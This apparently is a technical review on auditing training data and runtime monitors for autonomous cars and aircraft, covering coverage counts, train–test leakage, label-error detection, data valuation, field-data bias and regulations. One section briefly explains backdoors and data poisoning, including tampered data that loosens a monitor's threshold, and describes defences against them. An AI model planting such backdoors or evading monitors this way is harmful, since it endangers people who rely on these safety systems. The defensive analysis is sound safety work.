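For the difference in altitude, the data filled 90% of the bins but D was 1.04. Most records were within 500 feet, whereas the target was a bell curve spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. The same data were "good" by a second measure, Cramér's V. The two measures disagree partly because of empty bins. These would make D infinite, so the method treats each as holding one record in a million. If the target is an even spread over 100 bins, seven empty ones are enough to make an otherwise perfect data set fail. The chi-squared test, which is an option in EASA's guidance, was not useful here because, with so many rows, it rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost exactly.

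The check depends as much on the target distribution as on the training data. The researchers recommend taking the target from real operations if possible, and otherwise from simulation, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. They assumed a bell curve for their own target, but admit that real encounters probably cluster at small altitude differences, as their data did.

Even with records from real operations, the true proportions of operating conditions remain uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) combines observed counts with a range of prior assumptions and reports the distance between data set and operation as an interval. A wide interval means developers need more operating data before they can judge how well the two match. The lower end of the interval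 can be too high, because the method checks only the extreme assumptions. Suppose half of a data set shows night driving, and the extremes put the true share at 40% and 60%. The distance is 0.1 at both extremes, but 0 if the true share is 50%. The upper end, which matters more for safety, does not have this problem.

Operating records also help estimate how much a gap matters. *Blind-Spot Mass* builds on the Good–Turing formula, which estimates the probability that the next record shows a new combination by dividing the number of combinations seen exactly once by the number of records. If 10,000 independent records include 120 combinations seen only once, about 1.2% of future driving will involve combinations the records lack. Records taken a fraction of a second apart would make this estimate far too low, because few combinations would occur only once.

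Completeness and representativeness conflict when dangerous conditions are rare. If fog makes up 1% of driving, a representative set of 10,000 images has 100 foggy ones. Even if the network gets all 100 right, its error rate in fog could still be as high as about 3%. Raising the share of fog to 10% gives 1,000 foggy images but makes the overall test result misleading. A network that errs on 2% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones would have an error rate of 3.8% on this set and 2.2% on the road. Developers can correct the overall figure by weighting each foggy image by 0.1 and each clear one by 1.1. A conformal threshold calibrated on the enriched set needs a similar correction.

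Whether the enriched set counts as representative depends on the definition. Cappi and colleagues require the data to match a specified distribution, so the set could qualify if developers specified 10% fog. It would not meet the definition that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take from a standard, which refers to the actual environment. It seems best to train on extra fog and test separately on the natural mix and on each rare condition.

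### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when training gives a network information that it would not have in operation, which inflates its test results. A common cause is near-identical images appearing in both the training and test sets. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports advice to separate the sets by place, time and feature. It also describes a check that gives similar-looking images similar short codes and searches for matches across the sets.

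Images of the same runway look very similar, so Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway in the same set, with 22 runways for training and five for validation during development. The 7,868 images therefore show only 27 runways, a gap in coverage that can't be seen from the flight parameters. If one runway in ten has an unusual surface, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five validation runways has it. The separate test set, with 79 other runways, would almost certainly include one.

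*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured leakage in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public data sets used to train networks that map lane markings, road edges and crossings from camera images. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, so a network could score well by remembering the place. With new splits that separated training locations from evaluation locations, some methods lost more than 45 points on an accuracy scale of 0 to 100.

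The original splits separated recordings by time. That works for detecting vehicles, which have usually moved on when the recording car returns, but not for mapping roads, which are still there. The right split also depends on the intended use. A robotaxi confined to one district will revisit the same streets, so testing it on streets in the training data may be fair, but a car sold across a continent needs to be tested in cities absent from that data.

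Leakage can also make a monitor's threshold too tight. If the held-out images show the same runways as the training images, a nearest-neighbour detector will score them as very similar to the training data, and developers will set the threshold accordingly. Ordinary images of a new runway would then raise alarms.

### What the tags leave out

An audit can count only factors that someone has tagged. The runway images, for instance, have no weather tags. Other factors are untagged because no one thought of them.

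In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) added 20,115 age labels by hand to images from four data sets and tested eight pedestrian detectors on them. On average, the share of children missed was 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. Children are smaller in the image, which could explain part of this gap. The gaps for gender and skin tone were about 1 point or less, although at night the detectors missed women more often than men.

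Standard test sets can be too small to reveal such a gap. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that only 7% (about 41) of the 589 labelled people in one such set were children. If a detector missed 20% of these children, the margin of error on that rate would be about 12 percentage points either way.

A pedestrian's posture matters too, but data sets rarely label it. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, inferred the posture of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities from labelled joint positions. Eight detectors tended to miss people seen from the side, people standing with their legs together and people with straight elbows. The side view is especially important because people crossing the road usually appear side-on.

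The number of examples does not fully explain these errors. About 75% of the pedestrians had straight elbows, and side views were slightly more common than back views. Some detectors had trained on other data sets, where the shares may differ, but a common condition can evidently be hard for detectors too. An audit should therefore compare error rates between groups as well as counts.

A tag can also be too coarse. With one detector, ALFNet, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 28 percentage points and a hidden nose by about 4. A single "partly hidden" tag would cover both cases.

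Developers can look for missing tags by examining the network's errors. For example, Cappi and colleagues suggest that if the network mistakes a highway for a runway, developers list the features that should have ruled out a runway, such as cars, traffic signs or a central divider.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

A simulator can fill the empty bins with images whose labels are computed from the known geometry. The original runway data covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. For the successor dataset, Bougacha and colleagues chose 260 busy airports and rendered the same approaches with five image sources, three based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators. They planned 30 images per runway and source, spread over three distance ranges.

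Cleaning then created new gaps, leaving between 18,000 and 26,000 of the roughly 30,000 images planned per source. Airports in hilly country or with poor satellite imagery probably lost more images than others. Developers should therefore repeat the count after cleaning.

Bougacha and colleagues trained 11 detectors on different mixtures of the five sources. The detector trained on all five had the best average score, partly because it had trained on every source used in the test and on more images than the others. More convincingly, detectors trained on four sources did nearly as well, and they generally performed better on the missing fifth than detectors trained on one source.

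A real aircraft camera is another unfamiliar source, and these tests used only synthetic images. An audit should therefore count real and synthetic records separately. Even a few real images in a bin would help show whether the network performs worse on them than on synthetic ones.

Driving scenes made by a generative network need even more caution. The network learns from recorded driving, so it may be least accurate for situations missing from the recordings. It can produce a convincing scene of a rare event in which a vehicle moves unrealistically or the requested pedestrian is absent, and the scene would still be counted as an example of that event. Developers need to check that each scene contains what its tags describe, then test on real examples whether training on such scenes reduces errors.

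### Why developers find this hard to specify

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people about both safeguards. Most worked at five companies in industries ranging from telecommunications to cars, and two were academics with industry experience. The researchers grouped their answers into 17 challenges.

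Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One had been told to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant in practice. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four said they lacked guidelines for choosing data, and the study found that data selection often followed habit instead. Sometimes the available data determined the design domain instead of the reverse, as with the runway system, which was restricted to clear daylight.

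Monitors were no easier to specify. Five interviewees had trouble defining what to measure or where to set the limits, and four could not see inside the network, in at least one case because the supplier would not reveal the details. Interviewees also worried about the computing power a monitor needs in a car and about false alarms causing correct detections to be lost. One objected that responsibility for safety had moved from the network to the monitor, when it should rest on both. Heyn and colleagues agree, and recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two. A requirement on the network then leads to requirements on its training data.

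Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and company contacts helped choose the interviewees. But the finding is consistent with a later review by Naveed and colleagues, who concluded that monitoring research often overlooks practitioners' difficulties. Newer methods partly address the question about variety by listing the missing combinations, but how many records each combination needs is still mostly a matter of judgement. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once it has a single record, and suggest that future work calculate a minimum for each bin.

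## How are wrong, harmful or tampered training records found?

A coverage audit counts an image of a cyclist in fog even if its label is wrong, so finding wrong records takes a different check. Nobody can inspect millions of labels by hand, so most methods use a trained network to select records for people to review.

### Labels that a network disputes

Confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, searches for wrong class labels in four steps.

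1. Train a network on part of the data and have it predict the rest. Repeat this until every record has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.
2. For each class, take the records with that label and average the probabilities that the network gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each record, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The one with the highest probability is the likely true class.
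4. Flag the record if its likely true class differs from its label.

Suppose three objects labelled "cyclist" get cyclist probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the cyclist threshold is their average, 0.6. If an object labelled "pedestrian" gets a cyclist probability of 0.8, the method flags it as a probable cyclist. If the network gives pedestrians higher probabilities and their threshold is 0.9, the method would not flag an object labelled "cyclist" with a pedestrian probability of 0.8. Separate thresholds for each class prevent false flags when the network is overconfident about a class.

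The first step matters because a network can memorise the wrong labels it trained on and then predict those same labels. The theory also assumes that the chance of each labelling error depends only on the true class. That is reasonable for leopards, which annotators confuse with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. The assumption fits driving data less well, since annotators are more likely to mislabel a distant, half-hidden cyclist than a near one.

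Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used test sets and had five people judge each flagged record selected for review. The reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. At least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. The rate was 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits, 0.5% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10% for a set of sketches, with the digits lowest and the sketches highest of the ten.

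The true error rates are higher because confident learning misses many errors. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet images that it had not flagged, they found label problems in 16%, which puts the total for ImageNet near 20%. By that count, it had found less than a third of the errors. Many of the missed errors were photographs with two valid labels. The method had found between 40% and 50% of the errors where the network's alternative label was clearly right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning finds and those people recognise.

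Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers almost unchanged, but the ranking on the mislabelled images alone changed drastically. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th when judged by the corrected labels instead of the original ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the annotators' habitual mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to 9%. The comparison probably favours the ResNets, though, because a ResNet-50's predictions were used to flag possible label errors, and an image entered this subset only if people agreed with the suggested correction.

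### Missing and misplaced boxes

The common faults in driving data are missing or misplaced boxes, and wrong classes are a minor problem. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people mark every visible object in four standard image sets, then had at least 11 people judge each object's class. The table shows the faults they found in two sets of street scenes, as a percentage of the original number of boxes. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have a probability of at least 80% for their class.

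| Fault | Cityscapes, all | Cityscapes, clear | KITTI, all | KITTI, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 8.4% | 3.6% | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Misplaced box | 3.8% | 2.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong class | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

KITTI's 57% includes objects that the original annotators left without boxes in regions they marked "don't care", so it is not a plain error rate. Among clear objects in KITTI, misplaced boxes are more common than missing ones.

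Outside such regions, a missing box trains the network to treat the object as background. Missing boxes also distort test scores. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's own labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against the original boxes and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector without that training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook RT-DETR. KITTI is an exception to what Penquitt and colleagues describe as largely stable model rankings across their four datasets.

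A missing box has no label to check, so the usual method is to run a detector and look for predicted boxes that match no label. Reviewing all of these boxes finds nearly every error, but at most about 2% of them are real errors. Ranking them by the detector's confidence works better. At the best threshold, this found 44% of the errors in Cityscapes, and 28% of the flags were correct. In KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the flags were correct. Three specialised methods did worse on all four datasets, although earlier studies had reported good results for such methods on artificial errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a detector on simulated errors and reports that it beats earlier methods on real errors too.

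An audit takes more work per error found when fewer of its flags are correct. In an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), asking 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian took 38 seconds of work in total, compared with 44 seconds to draw a box. At 38 seconds per flag, if only 28% of flags are correct, each error found takes about 135 seconds of checking. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and even the best detection methods missed up to 66% of these errors.

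Boxes around moving objects can also be misplaced because of timing. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, during which a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m. Each box should show where the car was at one reference moment. If an annotator fits the box to points captured 30 milliseconds later, the box is 0.9 m too far forward.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports annotation errors of up to 2.5 m in two public data sets and one private one. The method fits a physically possible path to the lidar points, allowing for each point's capture time. The errors lay mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, and they were no smaller for nearby vehicles. The study covered only ten sequences from each data set, and the researchers picked the fastest ones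 from Argoverse 2, one of the three sets.

They then added random errors of the measured size to Argoverse 2's validation labels. One detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over its predecessor. Random errors may not represent the real ones well, because the real ones are systematic. A network trained on boxes that are consistently too far forward may learn to place its own boxes too far forward, and comparing its output with the labels would then not reveal the error.

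### Ranking tracks by plausibility

Driving data come in sequences, which give an auditor more evidence than single images. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) builds on model assertions, an earlier method that required engineers to write a rule for each kind of error. With learned observation assertions, the engineer names only the quantities to examine, such as an object's volume and speed, and the system, Fixy, learns from existing labels which values are common.

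To find objects that the annotators missed, Fixy works as follows:

1. Run a detector on the lidar data.
2. Link overlapping boxes across frames into tracks.
3. Discard every track that contains a human label.
4. Score each remaining track by how plausible its values are, and show people the most plausible first.

Fixy scores a track by averaging the logarithms of its likelihoods. Suppose a truck appears in two frames, its volumes have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed has a likelihood of 0.21. The track scores (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17. A track whose box changes size from frame to frame scores lower and is more likely to be a mistake by the detector. To look for these mistakes, Fixy reverses the ranking and puts the least plausible tracks first.

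The researchers found missing objects in 32 of 46 scenes in a public Lyft data set that professional annotators had labelled. Fixy's top ten suggestions for each of those 32 scenes included at least one missing object. On average, 69% of its top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for a hand-written assertion that ranked its alarms by the detector's confidence. On the researchers' own data, the figures were 76% and 71%.

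An exhaustive audit of one 15-second scene found 24 missing tracks, and Fixy had ranked 18 of them (75%) among its top ten for each class. One scene is too little to establish a detection rate. Fixy also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second close to the car, that the company's first audit had missed.

Fixy can suggest a missing object only if the detector found it. It may also rank an unusual vehicle low because few labelled vehicles have that size or speed, even though records of unusual vehicles are often the ones most needed in a data set.

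### Checking labels that software wrote

Companies increasingly use software to draw the boxes around objects, so audits have to look for different errors. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* notes that automatic labelling makes unpredictable mistakes, which slows human review. *AmodalBox* (2026) finds that boxes tend to be the wrong size when the lidar sees only part of an object, and suggests that estimating the object's shape separately in each frame makes the size jitter. Simple physics can catch some of these errors. The labelling process in *DriveFoundry* (2026) computes whether recorded motion is feasible, combines automatic checks with human review, and sends gaps in the evidence back to the part of the software responsible.

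A vision-language model can do some of the reviewing. In *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Mercedes-Benz used a detector to flag labels that differed from its own output, then asked a vision-language model whether each box contained the named object and fitted it. They planted errors in the KITTI dataset to measure how many were caught. Without extra training, GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes it was shown but only 59% of the misplaced boxes, and another model caught only 1% of the misplaced boxes. A smaller model they trained for the task caught 90% of them. Newer general models may need less of this training.

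In a test with errors planted in about 30% of the labels, the full system removed 696 of 758 wrong labels along with 46 good ones, so 94% of its flags were correct. On the original labels, only 39 of its 71 flags (55%) were correct, because false flags make up a larger share when errors are rare. Vasa and colleagues note that the good labels removed often belong to rare or ambiguous cases, so automatic deletion can undo part of a coverage audit. The same risk applies when developers drop misclassified images before fitting a monitor. Vasa and colleagues also warn that a detector can learn a consistent labelling mistake as if it were correct and never flag it.

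### Estimating what a record contributes

A record can have a correct label and still make a system worse. Data valuation estimates how each record affects the trained network's behaviour. Retraining the network without each record in turn would measure this directly, but a large data set would need millions of training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained network. If f measures performance, removing record z from n records changes f by about

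(1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) describes how the error on that record changes with the network's parameters, H is the curvature of the average training error per record, and ∇f describes how performance changes with the parameters.

A simple example is a model whose only parameter is the average of its ten training values. If the error is half the squared distance from the average, the curvature is 1. When the average is 5, the formula predicts that removing a value of 14 changes the average by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The actual change is −1, from 5 to 4.

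Robots should be judged by whether they complete the task, which their error on single actions may predict poorly. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs the trained policy and records whether each run succeeds. It estimates how strongly each human demonstration pushed the policy towards the actions it took, adding this influence for successful runs and subtracting it for failed ones. Developers can then remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals, or choose those with the highest totals from a new batch.

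In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding the bin and one-third involved picking it up. The researchers shifted the bin's weight so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. After *CUPID* reselected the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 84–88% of runs. A method that ranked demonstrations by general quality did not help, because it rated the more varied pick-up motions as poor. In another test, the robot had wrongly learned to associate a white background with one way of pulling a book from a shelf. Reselection raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

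Each real-world figure comes from 25 runs, so the true rate behind a measured 84% success rate could be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Removing data doesn't always help. One simulated task needed only about 15% of its demonstrations, but on another, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse.

The method needed 25 runs for each real task and up to 100 in simulation, and computing the influences took about as much processing as training the policy. That is practical for the 120 to 160 demonstrations in each real task, but harder for a driving company. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) found a standard approximation of the influence formula unreliable on its driving planner, because the curvature is difficult to invert for large networks. It proposes comparing gradients at several points in training instead, which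 avoids the curvature. As recently as November 2026, *PAD* (2026) described the valuation of single driving demonstrations as underexplored.

A record's value also depends on the test runs. If no test run takes place in fog, a demonstration recorded in fog can look worthless or even harmful. Developers should therefore check which conditions a low-value record covers before deleting it.

### Tampering and origin

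Someone who can alter training data can lower a network's accuracy in general, cause errors on one kind of object, or plant a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only when a particular pattern appears. A backdoor is the hardest to find by testing, because the network behaves normally on test images that lack the pattern. Tampered records can also widen the range of inputs that a monitor treats as normal, and tampered calibration data can move the monitor's threshold.

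The first defence is a provenance record for each file, which lists who recorded it, when and with which sensor, who labelled it, and what has changed since. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, changes if anyone edits the file. A digital signature shows which party vouched for it. Together, these can expose swapped files, unexplained additions and edits after signing, provided the records are secure. If a supplier turns out to be compromised, developers can also use the records to find and remove everything it delivered, then retrain.

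Provenance records, even with valid signatures, cannot reveal a label that was already wrong when the annotator signed it, or a misleading scene recorded by an untampered camera. The records are also often incomplete. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. They identified 18 recurring problems, including limited review and logging, and the lack of a feedback loop, without which annotators repeat the same mistakes.

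Statistical screens check the contents of training data for records far from others with the same label, labels that differ from a network's predictions, suspicious groups of near-copies, and suppliers whose data change a network's behaviour in unexpected ways. These checks can catch crude tampering and much accidental damage. They can miss records that look typical and carry plausible labels, and a network trained on tampered data may be unreliable for screening that data.

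Tampered records are also likely to be rare. Suppose 100 records in a million are tampered with, and a screen catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,100 records, of which only 90 would be tampered with. Many of the others would be unusual but genuine scenes, so deleting every flagged record would remove rare conditions from the training set. A small reference set, collected and stored separately, helps because changes to the main data do not affect it.

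### Data returned from the field

Vehicles in service record far more than their makers can store or label, so software must select which recordings to send back. Common triggers are a monitor's alarm, hard braking and a driver taking over. When the network fails without setting off a trigger, the recording usually stays in the car or gets deleted. The new training data therefore contain few examples of the failures the monitor is worst at detecting.

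Suppose a fleet's perception system makes 500 errors in glare and 500 in dust, and the monitor catches 80% of the glare errors and 10% of the dust errors. The developers receive 400 examples from glare and 50 from dust. Glare appears to cause eight times as many errors, so they collect more glare data, and the network stays weak in dust. A recorded event also helps only if someone can identify it afterwards, and Tesla told its regulator that it could not do this uniformly for crashes.

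Sending back a random sample as well avoids this bias but is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the network fails silently on one frame in 100,000, developers need about 300,000 independent frames for a 95% chance of including at least one failure, which someone must then notice. Slower checks on stored recordings can narrow the search. For example, Fixy can use frames recorded after an object appeared, which a monitor in the moving car does not yet have.

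Which data are most useful also changes as the network improves. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) points out that once-difficult scenes lose training value while new ones gain it, and recommends reassessing the data continually.

Retraining affects the monitor too. The stored class averages, boxes and activation patterns were computed from the old network's internal features, and the new network may represent the same image differently. Its confidence levels also differ, so thresholds on them need recalibration. Its model scope is different as well, so an error monitor must learn to recognise different mistakes. Checks that use only the raw image or an independent instrument are less affected.

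The evidence for a monitor can become outdated in the same way. Suppose a monitor caught all of 300 independent failures, which supports a miss rate below about 1%. Developers then retrain the network, partly on those failures, and the network now handles 250 of them correctly. Even if the monitor catches the other 50, that supports only a miss rate below about 6%, and it doesn't cover any failures the retraining introduced.

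## What do standards and laws require of monitors and training data?

Standards and laws influence what evidence developers produce, who checks it and what happens after a system enters service. As of December 2026, most documents that specifically address learned components are voluntary or still drafts. None of the main documents sets a maximum miss rate for a monitor or a minimum number of training records for each condition.

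### What EASA wants monitored

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, is guidance, not law. It lists objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or act under human oversight (Level 2). A proposed third issue (EASA, 2026) adds Level 3, which includes aircraft that fly with little or no human intervention. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

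The guidance asks developers to build systems that can monitor

- whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution,
- whether their outputs stay within stated performance limits,
- whether confidence in those outputs stays at the specified level.

Range and distribution need different checks. If the ODD allows approaches up to 4 degrees off the centreline, an approach at 5 degrees can be identified immediately as out of range. If every approach in a month were between 3 and 4 degrees off, each would be in range, but the distribution would be wrong for a network trained on the whole cone. Detecting this would require comparing data over many flights.

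EASA uses the term "situation representation" for a machine's picture of its surroundings, its own state and the state of its user. Under the guidance, systems that collaborate with people should build such a picture and support a shared understanding with the user. Valentin and colleagues, who monitor a landing network's internal features, read the guidance as naming this representation as a third target for monitoring. However, the guidance does not explicitly call for monitoring it or equate it with a network's internal features.

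Developers should also ensure that the monitors' results are recorded. Airlines can use the records to manage safety, developers to look for drift, and investigators to reconstruct an accident. Pilots should receive procedures for responding to alarms. They should also receive timely warnings of unsafe conditions, but the guidance does not define "timely" in seconds.

### EASA's data requirements

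Before collecting data, developers should write down requirements for

- relevance, completeness and representativeness,
- accuracy, resolution and the quality of labels,
- origin, and traceability through every processing step,
- protection against corruption,
- independence of the training, validation and test sets.

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the ODD into small boxes and counting the records in each, much like the coverage counts for the runway images. It commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete methods. The researchers were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that completeness must be assessed case by case, using several methods and extensive expert judgement.

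The guidance says developers should choose their statistical tests for representativeness in advance, so that they can't pick whichever one their data happen to pass. It also warns that simple parameters such as brightness may not describe images well enough, because nobody can list every possible background.

Its rule on independence is weaker. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the training or validation set, but two images of the same runway taken a second apart are different data points. The driving dataset nuScenes could therefore satisfy this rule even though its training and test locations overlap.

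EASA also asks for "generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse a network may perform in operation than in development. One classical bound on this gap is

√[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how many different patterns the type of network could fit. For d = 1 million, n = 100 million and δ = 0.05, the error could be 23 percentage points higher in operation. Reducing that to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and allows bounds from test data instead. With 10,000 independent test images, the true error rate is at most about 1.2 points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. That is far more useful, but it holds only for conditions like those in the test.

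### Aviation rules in preparation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a rule-making proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months. EASA's September list of its recent work for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities did not include a second proposal (EASA, 2026).

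The engineering organisation SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their committee was formed in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that publication was due in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

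The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change in operation. It also excludes components whose failure would be more serious than "major", the third-highest of aviation's severity classes. It therefore excludes a network whose error could directly crash an aircraft, unless the rest of the system reduces the consequences. This exception gives developers a reason to add a monitor and a fallback.

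ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017, covers designs like Simplex. Developers write the monitor as conventional software and certify it separately.

### Rules and standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, low sun may hide a pedestrian from a camera that is working as designed. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified. They also have to watch for new hazards after release.

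ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar principles to learned components in road vehicles. It covers data sets from requirements to maintenance, as well as safety measures during operation. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and must later convert, renew or withdraw.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, but sets no general pass mark. Its principal author was Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash. One of its main tools is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. If a company claims that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of dust clouds, and field data show that it misses 5%, the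 company has to revise the claim or the system.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UN regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The system must detect when it is reaching its limits and prompt the driver to take over. It normally waits at least ten seconds for a response before beginning a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

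A broader UN regulation on automated driving was still not in force in December 2026. A UN working party approved a draft in January, and its parent body was due to vote in June. If adopted then, the regulation could take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. Under the draft, manufacturers would need a safety management system, a safety case, tests, and reports on vehicles in service.

### Data standards and the EU AI Act

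The ISO/IEC 5259 series sets general standards for data quality in machine learning. Its five main parts, published in 2024 and 2025, cover terms, measures, management, processes and governance. A company can use them to calculate the share of correct labels, for instance, but has to decide for itself whether 97% is enough. *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, also sets no binding threshold.

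Article 10 of the EU AI Act turns similar expectations into law for high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also consider where the data came from, how people labelled them, what gaps remain, and where and how the system will be used. The terms "sufficiently" and "as far as possible" are open to interpretation.

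Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft regulated under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps these products outside most of it. The Act instead amends the vehicle and aviation laws. The aviation clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, requires new rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* collects this clause and the corresponding changes to vehicle law.

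Transport rule-makers must take into account the EU AI Act's requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which is a weaker duty than direct compliance. For aviation, EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The Act's duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter from these requirements, so incident reporting for vehicles and aircraft depends on transport law.

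The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety laws, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay has little direct effect on a carmaker's data duties, because those will come from vehicle rules with their own dates. The amendment also extended the aviation clause to further rule-making powers. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, this leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

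### How a safety case uses a monitor and a data audit

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and the part of the argument that links the evidence to a claim.

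Hodge and colleagues, also at York, add that testers independent of the developers must verify the network before deployment. In operation, the system must log any breach of its safety requirements, because a breach can invalidate the argument.

The taxiing aircraft that steers by camera can serve as an example. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes both the aircraft's monitor and a set of training runs. If the main claim is that the aircraft stays on the runway, two branches of the argument might look like this.

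| | Branch resting on the monitor | Branch resting on the data audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A fallback takes over before a bad estimate steers the aircraft off the runway | The training data cover the conditions in which the aircraft taxis |
| Evidence | Detection and false-alarm rates, response times, tests of the fallback | Counts for each condition, checks of sampled labels, records of origin |
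| Main assumption | Dangerous errors show up in signals the monitor receives | The list of conditions leaves out nothing important |

The monitor branch is weakest when a wrong estimate looks normal. The monitor's signals come from the aircraft itself and can't include its true position, as He and Schumann note. Their monitor also reads the navigation system, but this helps only if that system is accurate enough to expose the error.

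The weakest part of the data branch is the list of conditions that the training data should cover. The training runs that He and Schumann examined started from various positions and covered normal taxiing, but none included an aircraft entering halfway along the runway. Designers have to decide whether that case matters, and if nobody thinks of it, an audit can report full coverage even though the case is missing.

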